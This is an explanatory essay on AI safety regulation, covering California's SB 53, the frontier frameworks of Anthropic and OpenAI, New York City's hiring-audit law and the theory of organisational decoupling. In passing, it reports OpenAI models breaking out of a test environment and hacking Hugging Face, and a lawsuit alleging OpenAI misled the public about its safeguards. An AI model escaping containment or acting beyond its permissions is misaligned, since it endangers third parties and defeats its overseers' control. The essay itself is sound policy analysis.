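Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much less detailed than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards for them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the California and EU rules. It described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its safety work.

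Having two documents can be innocent, because a company that can be fined for breaking any line of its framework will leave out experimental practices that it may need to change next month. But it also means the state can enforce only the weaker document.

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow even its own framework. OpenAI had said in it that it would assess each new model for hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three for each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI published no tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

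OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for hacking, "Critical". It said the newer document explains how those practices meet legal requirements.

Anyone could have spotted the missing tiers, but judging whether the omission mattered is harder. It may not have mattered for hacking, because OpenAI had tested for that danger and reported a worrying result under another name. It more likely mattered for loss of control, because according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that July. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but outsiders cannot check, and only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53.

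California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the court agrees, a company's safety promises could carry legal weight even if they are not in its SB 53 framework.

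SB 53 had been little help with the break-in. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said this one did not meet the threshold. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. This was a design failure, because the legislators based the definition on the harm they feared and left out the kind of warning that might help prevent it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

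### New York's hiring law

New York City had already tried making companies publish evidence about their algorithms. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

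The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

For the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

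The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law. Some presumably did not use such software. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to theirs, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if its score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer can therefore have a recruiter look at the score alongside a CV, decide that neither outweighs the other, and publish nothing. The employer does not have to explain that decision to anyone, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company with no audit on its website uses no algorithm, has found a loophole or is ignoring the law.

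Using the loophole deliberately is gaming, and employers have a good reason to do it. A poor ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas an employer that publishes nothing faces no penalty unless the city investigates. An employer might also honestly conclude that the loophole applies, after reading the definition without considering its purpose.

SB 53 leaves less room for this because it covers companies mainly based on their computing power and revenue, so a large developer cannot easily claim that the law does not apply to it. The developer still has discretion over what it writes in its framework.

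### When the paperwork parts from the work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for such gaps in a 1977 article. They argued that formal organisations often adopt rules and departments because society expects them to, and looking legitimate brings them support. If the official structure would interfere with daily work, people keep the work separate from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also expected decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection, because it would expose the gap.

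The hospital records that listed far more safety checks than cameras captured are a good example. Among AI companies, the best example is xAI, which published a limit and a week later released a model that exceeded it. The Future of Life Institute's panel found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

The Astra case is only partly an example of decoupling. OpenAI's document for regulators does seem to have diverged from its routine testing, but the testing continued under a different policy. Decoupling can therefore hide good practice as well as bad, since a regulator who read only the legal framework would have underestimated OpenAI's work on hacking and might have overestimated its work on loss of control.

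New York's employers fit the theory poorly, because it predicts audits done for show and most employers posted no audit. Organisations have little reason to audit for show if nobody expects to see the result, and the law let employers decide whether it applied to them. Many may also have had nothing to audit.

Most framework gradings cannot test the theory because they compare one document with another. The Future of Life Institute reports that five leading American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The laws may have improved safety, or only the documents. To find out, somebody would have to compare a company's framework with what its staff did before a particular release.

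In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described another form of decoupling, in which people follow the official procedure faithfully but it does little to achieve its stated goal. SB 53 could encourage this kind of design failure, because a company avoids fines by following its framework whether or not the framework reduces any danger.

### What checking would take

Under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and relies on public bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes so fast that detailed rules might soon be wrong, while waiting for certainty could leave people unprotected. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so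 California's early choices may spread.

The report finds that California's system for checking compliance is unfinished. The state still has to settle how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and build up the pool of people and organisations able to evaluate models. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state currently has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. A small nonprofit made the Astra allegation after reading public documents. In September the attorney general said the state was monitoring the industry's compliance, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative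 Subpoena* (2026).

Inspectors also need to understand what they are inspecting. In 2025 New York State's comptroller audited how New York City enforced its hiring law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies under the same law, with access to the same websites, and found at least 17 possible cases.

Gallagher doubts that better auditing would be enough. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably report that it had, because the framework requires so little. Gallagher would rather copy US financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit board writes the standards, a government agency oversees the board, and companies cannot write the rules for their own audits. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of detail, arguing that the technology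 is moving too fast for lawmakers to choose the best standards.

Ball's objection is strong against writing test scores or a number of attempts into a statute, but weaker against an expert board that can revise its standards every few months. Anthropic could not keep such figures current even in its own policy. The board could also publish the reason for each requirement, so that a company using an unusual model could tell when the standard test no longer measured the danger. But it would need members who understand frontier models and do not depend on the companies that build them, and few such people exist.
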